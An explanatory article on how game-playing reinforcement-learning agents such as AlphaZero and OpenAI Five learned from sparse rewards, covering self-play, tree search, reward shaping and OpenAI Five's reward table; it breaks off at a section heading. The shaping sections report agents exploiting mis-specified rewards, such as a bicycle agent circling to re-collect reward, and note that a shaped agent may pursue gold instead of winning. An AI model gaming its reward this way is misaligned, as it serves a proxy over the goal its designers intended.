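# How game-playing agents were trained to win: self-play, reward shaping, human imitation and world models

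## Learning from a reward that comes only at the end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change in response, and it sometimes receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions lead to more reward. Researchers have long tested reinforcement learning on games, partly because a computer can play the same game millions of times and partly because the rules determine who won.

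The best-known results came between 2016 and 2022. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. In 2019 OpenAI Five defeated the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II. In 2022 OpenAI trained an agent that could make diamond tools in Minecraft.

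All of these projects sought a goal, such as a win or a diamond in Minecraft, that comes only after a long run of actions that earn no reward themselves. They dealt with this delay in different ways. AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself. OpenAI Five received extra rewards during the game, with weights that its designers chose by hand. AlphaStar began by imitating human players. The Minecraft agents learned from videos of people playing or, in later work, inside a learned model of the game.

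### Policies, returns and the update rule

An agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to probabilities over its actions. In these agents, a neural network computes the policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a network for OpenAI Five with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one play of a game, from the start until the game ends or reaches a time limit.

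The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counted for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with a single reward of 1 at the end of the episode and γ = 0.99. An agent that gets there in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so discounting favours speed. In a long game the same factor is ruinous. After 20,000 steps, roughly the length of a Dota 2 match, a final reward of 1 would weigh about 10⁻⁸⁷ at the first step. Long games need a γ very close to 1 (0.99995 would still leave 0.37 of the reward after 20,000 steps). For chess and Go, Plaat sets γ to exactly 1, and a win then counts the same however late it comes.

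A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a situation if it keeps following its current policy. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, a value of 0.2 for a position means that the agent wins from positions like it about a fifth of the time (ignoring the discount).

How does the reward change the policy? The simplest recipe is the policy gradient, and its oldest form is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The agent plays an episode. For every action it took, the algorithm compares the return that followed with the return it expected, and makes the action likelier if the return was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Discounting aside, the step for action number k is

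θ ← θ + η × (Gₖ − b(sₖ)) × ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here θ is the parameters, η is a small step size, Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and b(sₖ) is a baseline for the situation sₖ, usually the value function. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to raise the log-probability of the action taken. The bracketed term determines the size and sign of the move.

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses only between attacking and waiting, with the probability of attacking equal to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the agent attacks half the time, and the direction factor for an attack is 0.5. Suppose also that η is 0.1 and the value function predicts 0.2. If the agent attacks and wins, the bracket is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, θ rises by 0.04, and the probability of attacking rises from 50% to 51%. If it attacks and does not win, the bracket is −0.2, θ falls by 0.01, and the probability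 falls to 49.75%. The win changes the policy more because it is further from the predicted value.

### When every episode returns the same number

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. Rewards for winning at chess or Go, or for finding a diamond, are sparse. If the agent never reaches the reward, every return is zero, and the value function, which learns from those returns, soon predicts zero too. The bracket in the update rule is then 0 − 0, so the parameters stop changing. In the toy case, the agent keeps attacking half the time.

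Any constant return has the same effect, on average, as a return of zero. Suppose every episode returns −1, as it would for a beginner who plays only against a world champion, and there is no baseline to subtract. Each attack then lowers θ, and each wait raises it by the same amount. The agent does both equally often, so the changes cancel on average. This holds for policies of any size, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one and cannot all fall together. The policy learns from differences between returns, so if every return is the same, the outcomes contain no information about how to improve.

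### Sixty attacks in a row

Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, is a stark example. Almost everything in the game begins with wood, which a player gets by hitting a tree until a log comes loose. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), agents used the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, at 20 actions a second. Even an agent already facing a tree has to hit it for about three seconds to get a log, which takes 60 attack actions in a row.

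A policy that attacks half the time, independently at each step, has a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance, or about 9 in 10¹⁹, of making the sixty attacks in a row needed for one log. It would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ actions on average to complete its first such run, which is about 3.7 billion years at 20 actions a second. In an hour of play, or 72,000 actions, the chance of getting a log is about 3 in 100 trillion. A thousand computers playing in parallel would still need about 3.7 million years on average.

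That chance depends heavily on the probability of attacking at each step. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of sixty attacks in a row becomes about 1 in 560, which any modern training run would hit within minutes. Biasing the agent toward attacking before training starts therefore helps more than training for longer. The update rule cannot create this bias, because all the returns are equal until the agent gets its first log.

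The 2⁻⁶⁰ figure depends on the controls as well as the game. Earlier Minecraft research often ran at a lower frame rate and gave the agent ready-made commands for attacking and crafting. Baker and colleagues judge that the interface human players use makes most simple tasks "near impossible" for reinforcement learning from scratch. Different controls could remove this obstacle.

Researchers have general-purpose methods for finding rewards by exploring. The simplest is to occasionally pick a random action instead of the one that looks best, but this doesn't help with a task that needs sixty identical actions. Murphy describes a variant that repeats the random action for a random number of steps, which is the kind of repetition the tree task requires. Other methods add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given situation. Each method assumes that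 rewards tend to be found in a certain way, such as through repeating actions or trying unfamiliar ones, and how much it helps depends on how well that assumption fits the game.

### One winner in every game

When a policy plays a two-player game against a copy of itself, any game that ends in a win gives one copy +1 and the other −1, whether both play at grandmaster level or move at random. Because the copies are equally strong, the expected return is about zero, so the winner's actions come out one point better than expected and the loser's one point worse. This difference gives the update rule a learning signal from the first game.

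The argument holds only if games end in a win for one side. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the AlphaZero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, and they stopped over-long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws. Two copies that only shuffled their pieces until the limit would score 0 every time and learn nothing. This can't happen in Go, where games end in a win or a loss. The opponent also has to be about as good as the agent, because if a champion replaced the copy, the agent would go back to scoring −1 in every game.

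Self-play deals with the problem of getting any reward at all, but it doesn't show which moves earned that reward. The winner of a random game of chess has made about forty moves, most of them pointless and a few awful, and the update rule makes all of them more likely.

### Finding a success and learning from it

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) separates exploration from credit assignment with a small puzzle that researchers often use. An agent must pick up a key, carry it to a door, and open the door to reach a reward. Exploration means getting through the door for the first time, which at the start can only happen by luck. Credit assignment means working out afterwards that picking up the key mattered and the wandering in between did not.

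The same survey distinguishes sparse rewards from delayed ones, which the literature often treats as the same. With a delayed reward, the agent's actions constantly affect the outcome, but the effect shows up late. With a sparse reward, in the survey's narrower sense, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in rare cases. By that standard, the reward for the log is sparse, and the reward for winning at chess between equal copies is delayed. People usually call both sparse because the reward is zero at almost every step.

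The toy policy shows that exploration and credit assignment can be largely separate problems. Suppose an episode consists of sixty actions facing a tree, and the agent happens to attack all sixty times and gets its log. The return is 1, the prediction was 0, and all sixty attacks push θ the same way. One update raises the probability of attacking from 50% to about 95%, and the chance of a log on the next attempt from 9 in 10¹⁹ to about 1 in 20. Every action in the successful episode was necessary, so there was no credit to sort out. A real network in Minecraft would learn far less cleanly from a single success, but getting the log is still close to a pure exploration problem.

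When an agent plays chess against a copy of itself, it wins often, but each result is noisy evidence about any single move. A move that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51% gives a useful edge over a whole game. Telling it apart from a neutral move, at the usual standard of two standard errors, takes about 10,000 games in which the agent played it. Plaat points out more generally that the end result becomes less reliable evidence about an action as more steps separate the two, and that collecting more samples to compensate takes a lot of computation.

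A value function makes it easier to learn from a reward that comes only at the end. Once it estimates the chance of winning from each position fairly accurately, the agent can judge a move without waiting for the game to finish. If the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.3 right after the agent loses its queen, the drop can be attributed to the last move or two rather than to the forty moves that follow. This works only if the value function has been trained on returns that differ. If every return was zero, it predicts zero everywhere and doesn't help the agent reach a reward.

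An agent may still need to explore after its first success. Pignatelli and colleagues cite several studies in which standard algorithms struggled to learn from a handful of isolated successes, but did much better when the researchers replayed those successes more often. They write that how often an agent must succeed before it can learn is a fundamental open question.

### The five games

In chess, two players take turns on a board of 64 squares, and a player wins by checkmate, an attack that the enemy king cannot escape. Berner and colleagues put a typical game at 80 moves, counting both sides, with around 35 legal moves at each turn. Draws are common between strong players, and the rules also force one in some cases, such as when a position occurs three times.

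Go has simpler rules and a larger board. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A game lasts about 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each.

Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other in real time. Each player steers a hero with its own abilities, and the game ends when one team destroys the ancient, a building at the heart of the other team's base. A match takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which makes some 20,000 steps per episode, and at a typical step it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions while most of the enemy's doings were out of sight. (It played a trimmed version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes.)

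StarCraft II is also a real-time game, usually played one against one. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying the opponent's buildings or, far more often among good players, by making the opponent resign. A game runs to thousands of actions, and players have to scout to see what their opponent is doing. The agent in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* had to master the game's three playable factions, called races, each with its own units and buildings.

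Minecraft has no opponent and no set way to win, so researchers have to supply an objective. The diamond task starts the agent with nothing in a randomly generated world and asks for a diamond or, in a harder version, a tool made from diamonds. The agent must turn logs into planks, then use planks to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. It digs stone with the wooden pickaxe to make a stone pickaxe, then digs iron with that to make an iron pickaxe, because only an iron pickaxe can dig out a diamond. Researchers often reward the agent for each new item in this sequence. Baker and colleagues timed proficient human players, who took a median of 50 seconds (about 970 actions) to make a crafting table, 2.3 minutes (about 2,790 actions) to make stone tools, and more than 20 minutes (about 24,000 actions) to make diamond tools.

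Making a diamond tool in Minecraft therefore takes about as many actions as playing a Dota 2 match. But when two untrained teams play Dota 2, one of them wins whenever an ancient falls, whereas an untrained Minecraft player gets no reward, and playing with copies of itself doesn't change that.

### What needs help, and what the help produces

This raises the question of which sparse objectives an agent can learn from scratch and which need a prior, meaning knowledge the agent has before it learns from reward. A prior can come from recordings of human play, a designer's choice of rewards or controls, or an already trained network. Some projects used such aids even for contests, although the arithmetic so far suggests that contests need only self-play and other tasks need priors. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent by self-play, but Berner and colleagues found their extra rewards important for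 successful training. AlphaStar also had opponents to play against, but it began by learning from human games. Ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system and measure what is lost, can test whether those aids were necessary or only saved time.

An agent trained on a win reward may not pursue winning. Berner and colleagues state their goal as a policy that maximises the probability of beating professionals, but say that in practice they maximised a reward that also counts things like deaths and gathered resources. An agent trained that way might pursue winning, gold, or some mixture that no one wrote down.

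Even with a pure win reward, training could produce a network that works out how to win or one that has learned many habits that happened to go along with winning against the opponents it met. In the update rule above, the reward is used only during training, where it determines how far and in which direction the parameters move. The finished policy takes in observations and outputs action probabilities without needing a reward. Training made the actions that came before wins more likely, which is compatible with either kind of network. The two would look the same in familiar games but could act differently in a position that never came up in training.

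## Self-play from wins, draws and losses alone: AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from a single score per game, which was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, had begun by studying human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), learned Go without them. AlphaZero followed two months later and applied nearly the same method to all three games, with a separate network for each.

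AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position in a single pass, with a search that looks ahead. The search uses the network's evaluations to find better moves, and training then adjusts the network to match what the search found.

### The network and the search

The network is both a policy and a value function. Given a position, it outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. For chess, Silver and colleagues gave the network an output for each of 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Training starts from random parameters, so p and v are meaningless at first.

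Before every move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time, with 800 simulations per move during training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, give the rule that steers each simulation. At every position s in the tree, it takes the move a with the highest value of

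Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and ΣN is the total for all moves from s. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, or zero if there were none. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

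A simulation ends when it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the program adds it to the tree and uses v to update the averages back along the path, reversing the sign on the opponent's turns. If the simulation reaches checkmate or another end of the game, the program uses the exact result instead of v.

After the last simulation, AlphaZero divides each move's visits by the total to get a new set of probabilities, π. In training, it picks its move at random according to π, so that its games vary. In matches, it plays the move with the most visits.

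### One position, from search to weight update

Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and it puts v at 0.1, a slight edge for White. Let k be 1. The first simulation tries A, and the network values the resulting position at −0.2 for White. The scores for the next simulation are then:

- A: −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.1
- B: 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.3
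- C: 0 + 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.1

The second simulation therefore tries B. If the network values the resulting position at 0.3, B's score rises to 0.51, and the third simulation takes B again and continues to one of Black's replies. Suppose that after 800 simulations A has averaged −0.1, B 0.3 and C −0.25. The rule then gives about 40 visits to A, 756 to B and 4 to C, so π is 5%, 94.5% and 0.5%. The network had rated A twice as likely as B, but the search has reversed that preference before the game has a result.

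AlphaZero plays B, and thirty moves later White wins. The program stores the position together with π and the result z = +1. At some point training draws this position as one of a batch of 4,096 and computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result, here (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Averaged over many games, it is smallest when v equals the average result. If White wins 60% of games from positions like this one, draws 20% and loses 20%, training pulls v toward 0.4.

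The term −πᵀ log p is called the cross-entropy. To compute it, the program multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability under p by that move's probability under π, adds up the products and changes the sign. The result here is about 1.17. The cross-entropy is smallest when p equals π, so minimizing it trains the network to predict the search's move probabilities.

The term c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages large parameters and makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

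Training then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. All positions share these parameters, but suppose an update could adjust the outputs for this position alone, with a step size of 0.1 applied to v and to the raw scores behind the probabilities. B would rise from 30% to about 32%, A would fall from 60% to about 58%, and v would rise from 0.1 to 0.28.

If White had lost, v would have dropped to −0.12, but the move probabilities would have changed in exactly the same way, because in AlphaZero the result of the game trains only v. The search supplies a separate target for the move probabilities in every position, so a blunder in a won game need not become more likely. This is the big difference from the policy gradient, which makes all the winner's moves more likely, including blunders. In AlphaZero the result affects the move probabilities only indirectly, because a better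 v makes later searches better.

### What the search adds

A search guided by a random network can still find moves worth learning because the program is given the rules. An untrained network rates the 35 or so legal moves in a chess position about equally, so 800 simulations are enough to try each move several times. If one of them is checkmate, the simulation that tries it gets an exact +1, and most of the later simulations follow it. π then gives the checkmate the highest probability, before the network has learned anything about chess.

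Once the network has learned to value positions just before a mate, a search that starts a few moves earlier can reach those positions and favor or avoid them. The values learned from that search can then inform searches that start even earlier, and so on back toward the opening. In this way, a reward given only at the end of the game comes to guide moves in the middle of it.

The search also makes a fully trained program much stronger. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated their programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, while the same network playing its most probable move without search reached 3,055. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the complete version of AlphaGo that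 beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144. These ratings measure what search adds during play. The paper doesn't include a run trained without search, so the ratings don't show how much of the learning depended on search.

More simulations can also change which move AlphaZero chooses. Silver, Hubert and colleagues followed one search from a hundred simulations to a million in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final AlphaZero paper of December 2018. In that search, AlphaZero considered advancing its c-pawn but eventually advanced the d-pawn.

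The designers added random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the search tree so that the search would not just confirm what the network already favoured. In AlphaGo Zero, a quarter of each root probability came from this noise. A move the network had almost ruled out could therefore get a few simulations, and more if those went well.

### An opponent that keeps pace

When the program plays an equal copy of itself, either side can win, so the result depends on how well each side played. The results are therefore informative from the first game and remain so as both copies improve. A fixed opponent would not be informative throughout training, because a champion would be too strong at the start and a beginner would soon be too weak.

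Self-play provides a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that grow harder as the learner improves, without anyone having to design it. Large mistakes decide the games while both copies of the network play badly, and smaller ones decide them once the network has learned to avoid the large ones.

Silver and colleagues show this with games from different stages of AlphaGo Zero's training. After three hours, both sides greedily captured stones, much like human beginners. After 19 hours, the games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. After 70 hours, one game involved several battles at once and ended in a win by half a point. AlphaGo Zero did not always learn things in the order people do. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people are taught, much later in training.

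Self-play could also go in circles, with each version beating the last but losing to older ones, a problem that shaped the design of AlphaStar. To avoid getting worse, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. AlphaGo Zero did learn smoothly. AlphaZero dropped the test and always played with its latest parameters. The final AlphaZero paper still reports similar performance from every independent run.

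The weakness of this curriculum is that the program's only opponent is itself. If neither copy finds the refutation of a bad move, the result won't show that the move was bad. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu tested the method on Connect Four and Chomp, where they could compare each move with perfect play. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses. AlphaZero became strong at both games but didn't play either perfectly. A player in a winning Chomp position can always leave the opponent in a losing one, but AlphaZero did not do so consistently.

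When Kong and colleagues added a loss term that trained the policy on perfect moves, the program played entire games without error on a 10 × 11 Chomp board. In Connect Four it still made mistakes, but the first came later. The program thus became strong from the wins and losses of self-play alone, and training on perfect moves brought it closer to perfect play.

### Results, then and now

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps in each game. Each step used a batch of 4,096 positions, for a total of about 2.9 billion per game. Silver and colleagues then played it against a leading program in each game: the 2016 computer chess champion Stockfish, the 2017 computer shogi champion Elmo, and AlphaGo Zero in Go.

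| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |
| Match opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Match result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

The training times look short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years for the chess run, which produced 44 million games. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero, while the strongest version had trained for 3.1 million.

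AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, but still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network let it focus its simulations on far fewer, more promising lines. Stockfish at the time evaluated positions with features and weights that people had built and tuned over many years.

Programs of AlphaZero's type are no longer the strongest at chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, lost the September 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Stockfish, with 21 wins, 36 losses and 43 draws (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). It missed the next final, in which Stockfish beat a program called Reckless (*Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Chessdom) by 59–41, according to a participant in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*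 (2026). Stockfish has adopted a neural network for evaluating positions since AlphaZero appeared, but it kept its older style of search. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) therefore overstates AlphaZero's influence when it calls AlphaZero the program on which all modern chess engines are based.

### With and without human games

The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time. They then trained a copy of it further with the policy gradient, by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy won more than 80% of its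 games against the original network.

Inside AlphaGo's search, however, the network trained to imitate humans worked better than the copy improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins favors the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. AlphaGo therefore used the human-trained network to suggest moves, together with a separate value network trained on games the improved copy had played against itself.

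AlphaGo first learned from human games, but it could still play moves that humans were unlikely to choose. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

AlphaGo Zero began with random play instead. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. To compare self-play with learning from people more directly, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design on the KGS games. They tested both networks on games between professionals, which neither had trained on:

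| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, while the self-play networks were better at predicting the winner. The winner comparison follows the figures in the paper's table, although a sentence in its main text reverses it. With search added to both, the human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours. Evidently, a program can become better at winning while remaining worse at predicting expert moves.

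This experiment compares self-play with pure imitation, not with self-play that starts from human games. AlphaGo Master is closer to that second approach. It used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but began with human data, and in January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. It was rated 4,858 to AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 and lost their match by 89 games to 11.

Even so, the human data may not explain the gap. AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed input features and fast simulated playouts, while AlphaGo Zero used neither. The 100–0 result is even harder to interpret, because AlphaGo Zero had a better network design as well. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design were worth about 600 Elo points each, which together is most of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee.

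The experiments show that a program can become superhuman at Go without human games, but not that human games do lasting harm. If AlphaGo Zero had started from the human-trained network, with everything else unchanged, it might have ended up weaker, or it might have reached the same strength a few hours sooner.

### What the designers still supplied

AlphaZero had the rules of the game but no human games, opening book or table of piece values. Besides identifying legal moves, the rules gave its search a perfect simulator, which determined exactly which position followed each move, whether the game was over and who had won. If the 44 million chess games lasted a typical 80 moves each, the program ran about 2.8 trillion simulations during training. Without the rules, it would have had to learn what its moves do before it could look ahead.

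Silver and colleagues list a few smaller pieces of domain knowledge in the 2017 preprint. They matched the network's layout to the grid of the board. They gave it the facts that some rules depend on, such as whether castling is still legal and how often a position has occurred. They also scaled the exploration noise to the usual number of legal moves. AlphaGo Zero had also used the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected, which gave it eight training examples for every position. AlphaZero did not use this because chess and shogi lack the symmetry.

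Silver and colleagues also capped AlphaGo Zero's games at 722 moves, because random players can prolong a game of Go for a very long time by filling in their own territory and losing stones they could have kept. They scored the games with Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite score to any position, because the usual human scoring rules don't work when borders are still unsettled.

Self-play can also produce strong programs for games with hidden information. In chess, shogi and Go, the program always knows the exact position from which to search. Stratego, a board war game, hides the identity of each player's pieces from the other, and for years programs fell well short of the best humans at it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, reached a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars.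 Their program, Ataraxos, played 163 million games against itself and beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws (Slashdot, *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego*, 2026). A second network estimates the identities of the hidden pieces, and the program searches from positions that fit the estimate.

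## Rewarding intermediate steps: OpenAI Five

Unlike AlphaZero, OpenAI Five did not use search to produce a training target for each move. It chose actions directly from its network's probabilities and learned with a policy gradient method. To make learning easier, its designers used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for steps toward a win, such as earning gold, killing enemy heroes and destroying towers.

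Shaping can easily go wrong. In a 1998 experiment described in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it ended up circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it collected the reward again for the part of the circle that led toward the goal.

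### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state of the game. It might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

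F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down, so riding in circles brings no profit.

The proof takes a few lines. In an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

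Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀), where G is the original return. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return. The policy with the highest original return therefore also has the highest shaped return. The same argument works from any later state.

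When an episode ends, a nonzero potential Φ at the final state can change which ending the agent prefers. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, then at γ = 0.99 the last step earns 990 for the worthless ending and 109.9 for the good one. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the right order. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in a task that never ends, it is enough for Φ to stay within fixed bounds, because γⁿ approaches zero.

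Ng and his co-authors also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a bad policy optimal in some task, so a designer needs to know more about the task to use such a change safely. Grześ cites two groups who extended the theorem to games with several players. They showed that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. So self-play alone would not have stopped the theorem from applying to OpenAI Five.

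A good potential can make learning much easier. If Φ equaled the best policy's value function, the best action at each step would earn an expected shaped reward of zero, and any mistake would immediately earn less in expectation.

A poor potential can slow learning even though the best policy stays the same. In a navigation task from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the potential is lower the further the agent is from the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. Since the final potential is zero, an agent that steps into lava halfway to the goal gets a shaping reward of 0.5 for that step, while a step forward earns at most about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent steps into lava or reaches the goal, as the theorem requires. Early in training, though, the value function can't yet predict that total, and the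 immediate rewards favour stepping into the lava.

### The reward table

Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five rewards for results that human players generally consider good. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
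| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Every hero on the team |
| Unlocking "megas" by destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
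| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |

The designers made the reward for a kill negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, and they thought the total would otherwise be too high. If a kill brings 300 gold and 400 experience, the hero's total reward is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.0.

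Health is worth more reward when a hero has little of it. The paper's formula reduces the reward by 0.1 when a hero drops from full health to 90%, and by 0.44 when a hero drops from 10% to zero, plus the penalty for dying.

OpenAI Five's agents earned more reward for destroying a barracks than for winning the game. Winning earned 5 and destroying the ancient another 5, but destroying all six of the opponent's barracks and all eleven of its towers would have earned each attacker almost 70 before any adjustment. Most of the reward available in a game therefore came from things other than winning it.

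Team members chose the weights at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and changed them only slightly afterwards. The agents could still win when a reward was wrong. OpenAI (2018) reported that the version that first beat amateur teams had trained with a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25.

### Why the theorem does not cover it

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the guarantees "do not apply here". *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), an early description of the reward by a member of the team, shows the resemblance. Each hero has a score, and its reward at each step is the change in that score. For health, this works much like a potential. If a hero loses half its health and then regains it, the two rewards cancel.

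Gold works differently, because the agent keeps the reward for gaining it even after spending or losing the gold. Suppose a hero earns 500 gold, loses it, and earns 500 again. If the potential were the gold a hero currently holds, the rewards would be about +3, −3 and +3, for a total of about 3. OpenAI Five would receive about 6. The potential could instead be all the gold a hero has ever earned, but the theorem would then require subtracting the whole reward when the game ends, which OpenAI Five never did.

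Even the health reward has a smaller mismatch, because it is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ in front of Φ(s′). The difference at each step is only (1 − γ)Φ(s′), but if the agent stays in a high-scoring state for long enough, these differences add up to a discounted total of about Φ.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes one-time bonuses from repeated ones, and OpenAI Five's reward table contains both. A tower falls only once, so an agent can't collect its reward repeatedly, but the bonus can still favor a detour to the tower over a quicker win. Gold is riskier because an agent can keep earning it for as long as the game lasts.

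### Sharing the reward between ten heroes

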